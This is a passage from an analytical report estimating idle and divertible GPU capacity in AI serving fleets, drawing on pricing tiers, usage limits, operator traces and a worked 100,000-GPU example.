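|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 67% | 1.2 |

The second row gives almost the same night-time level as Ant's sample. A 30% share of automated requests is plausible for that sample, since sessions with only user-started tasks account for 61% of requests, so automated tasks must supply less than 39%. The daily cycle would still be substantial if half of all requests were automated.

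The daily cycle can also flatten without reducing the number of GPUs available to lend. Suppose a fleet needs 100 GPUs by day and 20 at night, so 80 are free at night. If the operator adds automated work that needs 100 GPUs at all hours, the fleet needs 200 by day and 120 at night. The share free at night falls from 80% to 40%, but the operator can still lend 80 GPUs. That number falls only if automated tasks replace requests that people would have made during the day, or if those tasks run mainly at night.

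At Ant, 88.3% of recurring automated work belongs to groups of tasks that typically repeat at least every 30 minutes. Someone who wants a check every few minutes can't postpone it until midnight. Longer jobs, such as a nightly code review or a report due by morning, are easier to move. If longer jobs grow faster than the frequent checks, they will compete with research for the GPUs that operators now lend to it.

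## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: what prices and usage limits reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run some of the largest serving fleets, but none appears to have published its utilization rate. They publish prices and usage limits, and their executives sometimes talk about shortages. This evidence is a fairly good guide to when GPUs are scarce, but a poor one to how many are spare at other times.

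Anthropic has disclosed the most, in the S-1 filing for its IPO. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the filing that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Free users took up to another 7%. The rest, at least 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

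These are shares of spending, and a GPU costs as much when it sits idle overnight as when it is fully loaded. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it allocates spending between serving and research, so outsiders can't tell which category includes a serving GPU's idle hours.

The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that Anthropic could shift GPUs from serving to research at night, as DeepSeek does. Suppose that serving, including for free users, takes an average of 34% of Anthropic's compute and varies over the day as DeepSeek's node counts did. Serving would then peak at 41%, leaving 59% for research at the busiest time. The quieter hours would raise research's average share by a modest 7 percentage points.

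According to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, a machine-written summary of a discussion, Anthropic uses Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips interchangeably. If so, it should lose less capacity to scheduling than Alibaba's shared cluster, where almost every job requires a specific GPU model. But customers can also reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developers may not control the hardware behind those services, and so may be unable to switch it to research even when it is idle.

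### Half price for customers who can wait

Google sells access to its Gemini models in four tiers:

| Tier | Price relative to standard | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | 175% to 200% | Seconds |
| Standard | 100% | Seconds to minutes |
| Flex | 50% | 1 to 15 minutes (target) |
| Batch | 50% | Up to 24 hours |

*New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Hassan Harrirou, 2026) introduced the flex and priority tiers on 2 April. Google's *Flex inference* describes flex capacity as off-peak and "sheddable", and warns that Google may preempt or evict flex requests when standard traffic spikes. If no capacity is available, the customer gets an error and has to try again later. Google doesn't move the request up to the standard tier, because that would double the bill without the customer's consent.

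OpenAI similarly charges batch rates for flex requests, which are slower and subject to "occasional resource unavailability". Classmethod's *Try out OpenAI API Flex processing* lists GPT-5.6 Terra at $12 per million output tokens on the standard tier and $6 on flex or batch. OpenAI also offers a faster tier, which it renamed from priority processing to Fast mode on 30 July 2026. Fast mode costs more than standard, but OpenAI notes that some Fast requests fall back to standard processing, so even customers who pay the premium sometimes can't get Fast capacity.

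The flex tiers are good evidence that capacity is worth less at some hours than at others. Google is selling GPU time that it expects to need back, much as Tencent runs offline work on GPUs that customers leave idle. But the 50% discount doesn't show what fraction of the fleet is spare.

Google's flex discount is 50% at all hours on all ten models that support flex, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to the new Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI runs a different fleet but offers the same discount. A price that followed spare capacity would vary by model and by hour. When GPUs are scarce, Google's flex customers get more errors rather than higher prices. Someone who sent flex requests around the clock and recorded the errors could learn when spare capacity runs out, but not how much there had been, because the errors also depend on how many other flex customers were competing for it.

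### Why patient customers cost less to serve

Work that can wait is cheaper to run even on a fleet with no idle GPUs, because the operator can use larger batches. In the decode example from the section on Ant Group, a batch of 64 produces 2,424 tokens per second. A batch of 256 produces 5,614, which cuts the cost per token by 57%, provided the work can tolerate a longer gap between tokens and the memory has room for the extra KV caches. An operator could offer a 50% discount from that saving alone.

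Batch jobs can wait, so they also need no extra capacity for the daily peak. At the peak-to-average ratio of 1.7 in Microsoft's trace, an operator needs 1.7 GPUs for each GPU's worth of average interactive load. A separate fleet processing queued batch jobs at a constant rate would need only one, or 41% fewer, without using any of the interactive fleet's hardware. Together, the two effects would make batch tokens about 75% cheaper to produce.

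In this example, a 50% discount would leave the operator a better margin on batch work than on standard requests, and the interactive fleet might still be idle all night. Flex probably gains less from large batches than a 24-hour queue does, because its customers expect an answer within minutes. More of the flex discount may therefore reflect spare capacity, but neither company publishes a breakdown.

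The premium for priority is similarly ambiguous. Some of it may pay for GPUs that Google keeps free in case priority customers need them, and some for smaller, faster batches.

### DeepSeek's night rates

Prices that change with the time of day are more direct evidence, and DeepSeek has used them twice. In early 2025 it cut the price of V3 and R1 by up to 75% between 12:30am and 8:30am China time. Chen's *AI by night* attributed the discount to heavy daytime demand that strained the company's servers.

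The second attempt began as a surcharge. Under a plan that The Next Web (2026) reported on 1 July, DeepSeek would double its prices at peak hours and leave them unchanged at other times. The increase it announced in August was much larger. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* gives these prices for V4-Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, per million output tokens:

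| | Peak | Off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| July plan | Twice the existing price | Existing price |
| Before the August change | $0.87 | $0.87 |
| After the August change | $3.96 | $1.98 |

The new prices took effect on 16 August, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably" by encouraging customers to choose when they run their tasks. But customers who moved all their work to the quiet hours still paid 2.3 times as much as before. The gap between peak and off-peak prices is evidence of a daily cycle. The general increase must have other causes, such as higher costs, stronger demand or a wish for more profit.

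DeepSeek's night-time discount had shrunk from 75% to 50% by 2026, but this doesn't show that it had less spare capacity at night. A company that can use its GPUs for research has no reason to sell a night-time hour for less than it is worth to its own researchers. If research becomes more valuable, the night price rises, even if customers leave just as many GPUs free. DeepSeek was moving GPUs to research at night when it offered the first discount, so research and discounted customer use were competing for the same hours.

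### Anthropic's peak hours

Anthropic has rationed its subscribers by usage instead of price. Each subscriber has an allowance for every five-hour session, with a separate limit for the week. In March 2026 the company changed the session limits twice:

- From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour allowance outside the hours of 8am to 2pm US Eastern time on weekdays. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) applied this to the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans but not to Enterprise.
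- On 26 March it made sessions run out faster within those same weekday hours on the Free, Pro and Max plans. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quotes the announcement by Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, who gave growing demand as the reason.

Shihipar estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. The change mostly affected Pro subscribers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that only around 2% of Max 20x subscribers, who have a much larger allowance, would notice a difference.

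Anthropic's peak window covers 30 of the week's 168 hours, including the 9am Eastern peak that Runway reported for video generation. The two companies have quite different products but seem to be busiest at about the same time, which makes it harder for American AI companies to cover one another's peaks by trading capacity. The window also suggests that Anthropic's GPUs were under least pressure late in the American evening and at weekends.

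Since weekly limits stayed the same, the March change mainly moved use from one hour to another. Shihipar advised subscribers to run token-intensive background jobs off-peak. Subscribers who always used up their weekly allowance could still do so by moving work to other hours, which reduces the number of GPUs the company needs at its busiest hour without changing the total number of tokens.

Doubling the off-peak allowance is weaker evidence of spare capacity than it might seem. Most subscribers don't reach their limits, so a higher limit doesn't change their use. If the subscribers who do reach them account for 20% of off-peak tokens, and all of them double their use, off-peak load rises by only 20%. Anthropic must have believed it could handle the extra load for two weeks, but it might have accepted slower research in return for the customers a promotion attracts.

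Anthropic announced doubled five-hour limits for Claude Code, its programming agent, on 6 May, according to TokenKarma's unofficial guide *Peak Hours and Usage Limits*. That month, IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) described a deal that gave Anthropic access to roughly 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site. The new hardware is a plausible reason for the higher limits, so the increase doesn't show that the March restrictions were unnecessary or left GPUs idle.

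### Rationed by day, idle at night

Anthropic's filing states that customer demand "exceeds available compute". Some of its GPUs could still be idle at times, because a company can turn customers away in the afternoon and have plenty of spare hardware the same night.

Suppose an operator has 100 serving GPUs, and demand follows a smooth daily wave between 40 and 120 GPUs. Demand exceeds 100 for eight hours a day, so the operator has to ration, and it turns away about 5% of the day's total demand. Yet 24% of its GPU-hours are idle over the day, and 60 of the 100 GPUs are idle at the quietest moment. If every customer it turned away came back at night, 20% of the GPU-hours would still be idle.

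Buying 20 more GPUs would end the rationing, but they would be used for only eight hours a day, and for most of that time only some would be needed. The share of idle GPU-hours would rise from 24% to 33%. Usage limits can therefore be a sensible response to a short daily peak, even if the fleet is mostly idle at other times.

Limits also don't prove that a company has run out of GPUs, even at the peak. If at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and internal use, the company could probably have served every Pro subscriber in March by taking GPUs from that work. Some of it would have been hard to interrupt, but probably not all. The March limits show how much compute Anthropic was willing to take from research for subscribers, which may be less than it could have taken.

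This evidence about divertible capacity is clearest for peak hours. When a company is restricting paying customers, moving any GPU to other work makes the restrictions tighter. How much capacity is available in the other 138 hours of the week depends on how quickly research work fills the idle GPUs, which none of the three companies reports.

### OpenAI's transfers from research

OpenAI has been more open about moving GPUs the other way, from research to customers. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and would release GPT-4.5, a large new model, to its $200-a-month subscribers first. Those on the $20 plan had to wait until the company added tens of thousands of GPUs the following week, TechPowerUp reported.

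A month later, OpenAI's new image generator became popular much faster than the company expected. Fortune (2025) reported on 28 March that Altman had announced temporary rate limits because "our GPUs are melting", and that free users would soon get three images a day.

The limits were not enough to meet demand. In May 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from research and slowed some features, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later said OpenAI had taken "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, which he called "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo.

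These statements show that OpenAI could move GPUs between research and products, and that its serving fleet had too little spare capacity for an exceptional launch. Neither man said how many GPUs were moved, how long the move took or when they were returned to research. An operator can spend a day moving machines for a surge that lasts for weeks, but would lose most of the benefit if the move took that long every evening in the nightly cycle.

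Brockman's regret suggests that OpenAI's research side could not make up much of its loss by using idle serving GPUs at night. The image generator had users around the world, who may have kept the fleet busy overnight. Alternatively, the borrowed hours may have been a poor substitute, since large training runs need thousands of GPUs for weeks without a break.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

The claim that AI companies' GPUs run at about 5% utilization has circulated widely in 2026. It comes from a report by Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud bills. The report covers tens of thousands of clusters that organizations rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and manage with Kubernetes, the most common software for running programs across many servers. The GPU data run until April 2026, and Cast AI collected all the data before these organizations turned on its automation.

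Press coverage extended the result to the whole industry. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* refers to "millions of GPUs" in its headline and claims that most of the AI infrastructure tech companies are buying does hardly any useful work. The millions in Cast AI's report are "compute resources", which include CPUs, memory, network and storage as well as GPUs.

It is also unclear which counter the 5% refers to. Cast AI's *GPU metrics exporter*, which gathers the company's GPU data, collects several that could plausibly be called utilization. One is graphics engine activity, which NVIDIA defines as the fraction of time any part of the graphics or compute engines was active. Others are SM activity and tensor activity. Graphics engine activity of 5% would mean that the GPU did nothing 95% of the time, whereas a GPU could show 5% tensor activity while decoding for as many customers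 as it can serve.

Cast AI uses "utilization" in more than one sense. One of its charts shows GPU sharing raising "GPU utilization" from around 100% to between 200% and 300%. No hardware counter can read 300%, so the chart evidently compares the number of GPUs that jobs requested with the number that existed, which is a form of allocation ratio. The claim that organizations have 20 times the GPU capacity they need follows from the 5% figure only if a GPU at 100% on the same counter could do 20 times the work within the latency target.

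Averaging may lower the figure further. If Cast AI gave every cluster equal weight, small test clusters would count as much as large services. Cast AI found one cluster of 136 H200s that sustained 49% utilization. If a sample combined that cluster with 99 others that had four GPUs each at 4.5%, the average across clusters would be 5%, but the average across GPUs would be 16%. Gil (2026), in *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization*, argues that better technique accounts for nearly all of the difference between the 136-GPU cluster and Cast AI's average. Gil is president of Cast AI, which sells the technique, and a cluster with more customers would show higher utilization regardless of technique.

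The sample probably contains a lot of waste. The organizations in it had at least considered a cost-cutting product, and according to the report, companies keep idle GPUs because they fear not getting them back. One customer, the e-learning company ALLEN Digital, ran seven models on GPUs that were always on but received requests only occasionally. Letting the models take turns on the same GPUs saved 20% at first, and further changes raised the saving above 70%. Alibaba Cloud had the same problem with rarely used models on its marketplace, on a larger scale.

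The fleets of leading laboratories are different. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate enormous traffic on a few models, which keeps batches large, and their research teams are ready to use any capacity customers leave free. Nothing in the report suggests that its sample includes their serving fleets.

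## How much of a fleet could be diverted: a worked estimate

Measurements of spare capacity in commercial fleets run from about 6% to 82%, largely because they measure different things:

| Operator | Date | Fleet | Measure | Result | Main cause of idleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2025, one day | 2,224 GPUs at the peak | Average number of GPUs moved to other work | 18% of the peak | Daily cycle |
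| Runway | July 2026 | Not published | Lowest demand of the day | Can be under half the peak | Daily cycle |
| Microsoft | 2024, one day | Not published | Average request rate relative to the busiest minute | 59% | Daily cycle and bursts |
| Microsoft | 2025 | Not published | Instances in a region on loan to outside customers | 25% at some times | Daily cycle and headroom |
| Alibaba's shared cluster | 2025, six months | 155,410 GPUs | GPUs without a high-priority claim | 32%, or 7% after low-priority jobs | Scheduling losses and an unpopular chip |
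| Alibaba's shared cluster | 2025, around midnight | 155,410 GPUs | Reserved GPUs that departments released | About 6% | Daily cycle |
| Alibaba Cloud's marketplace | 2025 | 1,192 GPUs for 47 models | GPUs saved by pooling | 82% | Separate reserves for rarely used models |
| Tencent | 2026, one week | 8,054 GPUs | Offline work done between customers' requests | Worth 27% of the fleet | Gaps between requests |
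| Ant Group | 2026, two weeks | Over 10,000 GPUs | GPU utilization on weekday nights | 61%, against 75% by day | Daily cycle |

### Why the percentages can't be added

DeepSeek's 18%, Microsoft's 25%, Tencent's 27%, and Alibaba's 32% and 82% can't be added because each is a share of a different total. DeepSeek's figure is a share of the peak number of GPUs it used for serving that day, while the 32% is a share of a cluster that also trains models. The 82% is a share of 1,192 GPUs, a small part of Alibaba Cloud's marketplace.

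They also count some idle time more than once. GPUs that an operator could free by pooling rarely used models are also idle at night, so they count towards what it could lend overnight as well.

Figures for a single cluster can differ widely. Li and colleagues report that jobs claimed 93% of the GPUs on Alibaba's shared cluster. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) uses the public version of that cluster's trace and puts demand at 255 million GPU-hours, or 43% of the supply of 588 million. One possible reason for the gap is that the public records leave out some jobs. The cluster also grew from 111,321 GPUs to 155,410 over the six months, so the same number of idle GPUs would be a larger share at the start than at the end.

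Equal percentages can have unrelated causes, too. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) models this cluster's power use and finds that the average was 82% of the maximum, the same ratio as for DeepSeek's node counts. DeepSeek's 82% comes from using fewer nodes at night. The cluster's power varied by only about 6% within a day, and its average was well below its maximum mainly because the cluster kept growing.

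### A fleet of 100,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 serving GPUs and needs all of them at the daily peak. If demand averages 59% of its peak, as in the Microsoft trace, 41,000 GPUs are free on average. If it averages 82%, as at DeepSeek, 18,000 are free.

Those numbers leave nothing for headroom or breakdowns. A more realistic estimate depends on these assumptions:

- Repairs keep 5% of the GPUs out of use, which leaves 95,000.
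- Customers' load never exceeds 85% of the working GPUs. The peak load is therefore 80,750 GPUs, and the other 14,250 are headroom.
- The operator keeps all 14,250 GPUs of headroom free day and night.
- Load follows a smooth wave with one peak a day. At the quietest moment it falls to 18% of the peak in the 59% case and to 64% in the 82% case.
- When load falls, the operator moves customers onto as few GPUs as possible.
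- Other work is always ready to use the free GPUs.

The average number of GPUs the operator can lend is then 80,750 × (1 − 0.59), or 33,100, in the first case and 80,750 × (1 − 0.82), or 14,500, in the second. Changing the reserves gives these results:

| Reserves | Average load 59% of peak | Average load 82% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41,000 | 18,000 |
| 5% for repairs | 39,000 | 17,100 |
| 5% for repairs, 5% headroom | 37,000 | 16,200 |
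| 5% for repairs, 15% headroom | 33,100 | 14,500 |
| 5% for repairs, 30% headroom | 27,300 | 12,000 |
| 5% for repairs, 15% headroom, failover between three regions | 22,100 | 9,700 |

The rows with 5% and 30% headroom match Dorsey and Kafonek's estimates for pools of 400 and 4 GPUs, respectively. An operator that splits its fleet into many small pools could therefore lend about a quarter less than one with a few large pools. But the daily cycle matters more than any choice of headroom in the table.

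Keeping the reserves at full size all night is a cautious assumption. If headroom and failover capacity shrink in proportion to load, the operator can lend 39,000 or 17,100 GPUs on average, regardless of how large those reserves are at the peak. The 14,500 may also be too low because DeepSeek's node counts already include any headroom it kept, so the calculation may subtract headroom twice.

The 59% case probably errs in the opposite direction. It compares the average with the busiest minute, and the busiest hour is likely to be lower. A smooth wave drawn through that one-minute peak underestimates the load at night.

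Moving customers onto fewer GPUs is the least certain step. If small batches explain why Ant Group's GPUs stayed so active at night, Ant left its customers spread over many GPUs that it could have emptied. An operator that does the same has few whole GPUs to lend, even when its load is low.

### Three kinds of diverted work

With 5% for repairs and 15% headroom, and ignoring the time it takes to move GPUs, the operator can lend the following:

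| Diverted work | Average load 59% of peak | Average load 82% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time only, for eight hours | 49,700 GPUs | 21,800 GPUs |
| All day, interruptible | 33,100 on average, from 0 to 66,200 | 14,500 on average, from 0 to 29,100 |
| All day, uninterruptible | 0 | 0 |

Night-time work gets a fixed number of GPUs for the eight quietest hours. That number is limited by customer demand at the start and end of the window, when it is higher than in the middle of the night. Averaged over 24 hours, this is equivalent to only 16,600 or 7,300 GPUs. The arrangement suits jobs that can finish or save their progress by morning.

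Interruptible work can use all the GPUs that customers leave free at any hour, but none are free at the daily peak. A job that needs 10,000 GPUs could run for 18 hours a day in the 59% case and 14 hours in the 82% case. It would also have to stop at short notice, and Duan and colleagues give 30 seconds as an example of the warning cloud platforms provide.

A job that can't be interrupted keeps its GPUs through every daily peak until it ends, so it can use only the GPUs that are spare at the highest of those peaks. A fleet with just enough GPUs for its peak has none to spare for such a job, however low its average load. This would be true even if customers needed only a tenth of the fleet for 23 hours a day and all of it for the remaining hour.

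A growing operator often has some capacity of this kind because it buys hardware ahead of demand. Alibaba's shared cluster grew by 40% in six months, and *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* describes the cluster's power use as growing in steps. Suppose peak load on the 100,000-GPU fleet grows at the same rate, and every three months the operator receives enough GPUs to last until the next delivery. Just after a delivery, about 15,000 working GPUs are spare even at the daily peak, and three months later none are. A one-month job could use about 10,000 of them.

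### How quickly the GPUs come back

The figures for interruptible work leave out the time a GPU takes to switch between serving customers and other work. Runway needs 20 to 60 minutes for each switch. In the 59% case, 66,200 GPUs stop serving customers every evening and resume every morning. At an hour per switch, this takes 132,400 GPU-hours a day, equal to the full daily capacity of about 5,500 GPUs.

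| Return time | What the operator can lend | Average load 59% of peak | Average load 82% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (Runway, slowest) | GPUs free because of the daily cycle | 27,600 | 12,100 |
| 20 minutes (Runway, fastest) | The same | 31,300 | 13,700 |
| About a minute (Alibaba, with time to load a model) | The same | 33,000 | 14,500 |
| Under a millisecond (Tencent) | The same, and headroom | 47,400 | 28,800 |

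Cutting the return time from an hour to a minute adds 5,400 GPUs in the first case and 2,400 in the second. Cutting it to a millisecond adds another 14,250 in each case, because the operator can then lend its headroom too. Alibaba's return time is too long for lending headroom, which has to absorb bursts that arrive within a second or two.

The difference between the last two rows is less abrupt in practice than the table suggests. Some headroom covers forecast errors that build up over many minutes, and an operator with a one-minute return time could lend that portion.

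The last row also overstates how much work gets done. Offline work at Tencent reached 78% of normal speed, and at that rate 14,250 GPUs of headroom do the work of about 11,000. The system that Liu and colleagues describe also needs GPUs with no customer request in progress, so the operator would have to keep its headroom as model copies that are serving no requests, rather than as free places in every batch.

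If GPUs can be recalled quickly, the failover reserve can be lent too. In a fleet with failover between three regions, lending that reserve with a one-minute return time would raise the average loan to 53,700 GPUs in the 59% case and 41,400 in the 82% case. The risk is that customers would face a delay if a region failed, usually of about a minute. Jaiswal and colleagues put the maximum time for taking back a running copy of a model at five minutes.

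### Models that need many GPUs at once

A large model can use free GPUs only if there are enough of them close together. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* finds that 30.8% of the machines in Alibaba's shared cluster can host a job that needs eight GPUs. Those machines hold 74.3% of the cluster's GPUs, so about a quarter of the GPUs are unusable for such a job even when idle.

The network further limits which GPUs a job can use. Counting all GPU types together, Li and colleagues found room for 144 jobs of 128 GPUs, but only 94 if all of a job's GPUs had to be under the same access switch. For jobs of 256 GPUs, this requirement cut the number from 70 to 35.

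If the same proportions applied to the 33,100 GPUs in the 59% case, about 21,600 would be usable in groups of 128, enough for some 170 copies of a model that needs 128 GPUs. About 16,500 would be usable in groups of 256. These figures are probably too low for a company that serves a few large models. The idle GPUs on Alibaba's cluster are scattered among the jobs of 81 departments, whereas DeepSeek can shut down a whole decode unit of 144 GPUs when traffic falls.

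The limit mostly disappears if the other work uses the same model that customers use. The GPUs are already linked and the weights are already in memory, so the operator only has to send different requests. An operator running extra copies of its own flagship model can therefore use more of its idle capacity than one running a different model of the same size.

### What customers notice

Customers notice a diversion only when it leaves too few GPUs for their requests. The 100,000-GPU fleet has 14,250 GPUs of headroom at the peak, and the operator could lend some of it to uninterruptible work and hope that demand matches the forecast. Suppose the actual peak differs from the forecast by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5%:

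| GPUs lent through the peak | Load on the remaining working GPUs | Peaks at which demand exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 1 in 90 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 1 in 7 |
| 14,250 | 100% | 1 in 2 |

With one peak a day, lending 5,000 GPUs would cause a shortage about every three months, and lending 10,000 would cause one about every week. The first row underestimates how often shortages would occur, because product launches and outages elsewhere produce larger surges than a normal distribution predicts. The table also leaves out bursts that last only seconds, which would cause delays more often.

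A mild shortage slows answers, while a severe one makes queues grow until the operator refuses requests or tightens usage limits. Limits can free a lot of capacity while affecting few sessions. On Ant Group's platform, Zheng and colleagues found that 5% of sessions sent 56.1% of requests. If the 100,000-GPU fleet had the same pattern and the operator cut those sessions' requests by a quarter, load would fall by 14%, freeing about 11,300 GPUs at the peak. These GPUs don't count as divertible capacity, though, because freeing them means giving some customers less service.

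### What the operator notices

Most of the GPUs that customers aren't using may already be doing other work, as DeepSeek's were at night. Runway's *No Idle GPUs* describes a similar arrangement within the company's research clusters. If a team has reserved 80 nodes and uses 50, other jobs can run on the remaining 30 until the team needs them back.

Diverting GPUs that already have work doesn't affect customers, but it displaces that work. For the 33,100 GPUs in the 59% case, the accounts look like this:

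| Free GPUs already in use for research or batch jobs | Diverted from idleness | Diverted from other work | Largest increase in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,100 | 0 | 36 MW |
| 90% | 3,300 | 29,800 | 4 MW |
| All | 0 | 33,100 | About zero |

The middle row uses the share of standby hours that low-priority jobs filled on Alibaba's shared cluster. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the 29,800 displaced GPUs are worth $1.4 million a day. The teams that lose them would see more evictions, longer queues and later results. Some might then buy capacity elsewhere.

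The power figures assume that an eight-GPU server draws 2.7 kW when idle and 11.3 kW at peak, as in the energy estimate cited earlier, and that displaced jobs draw as much power as the work that replaces them. Diverting part of a full fleet therefore barely changes the electricity bill. Alibaba's cluster seems to be nearly full, since *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* attributes only 1.58% of the power used by the cluster's computing equipment to unallocated GPUs.

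The effect on allocation records depends on the method. When a scheduler gives a free GPU to a new job, the allocation ratio rises. When one job replaces another, the ratio stays the same and the GPU-hours move from one team's account to another's. When two jobs share a GPU, as at Tencent, the GPU may already count as fully claimed, so the extra work appears only in utilization or in the number of tokens produced.

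Diversion can also raise a company's bill for outside capacity. Krea's *Bending the Kubernetes Scheduler* describes how the company, which sells AI image and video tools, sends work to outside capacity only when its own cluster is full with research or customer requests. If an operator with this arrangement diverted 1,000 GPUs for eight hours while its cluster was full, and rented replacements at $2 per GPU-hour, it would pay an extra $16,000 without its customers noticing.
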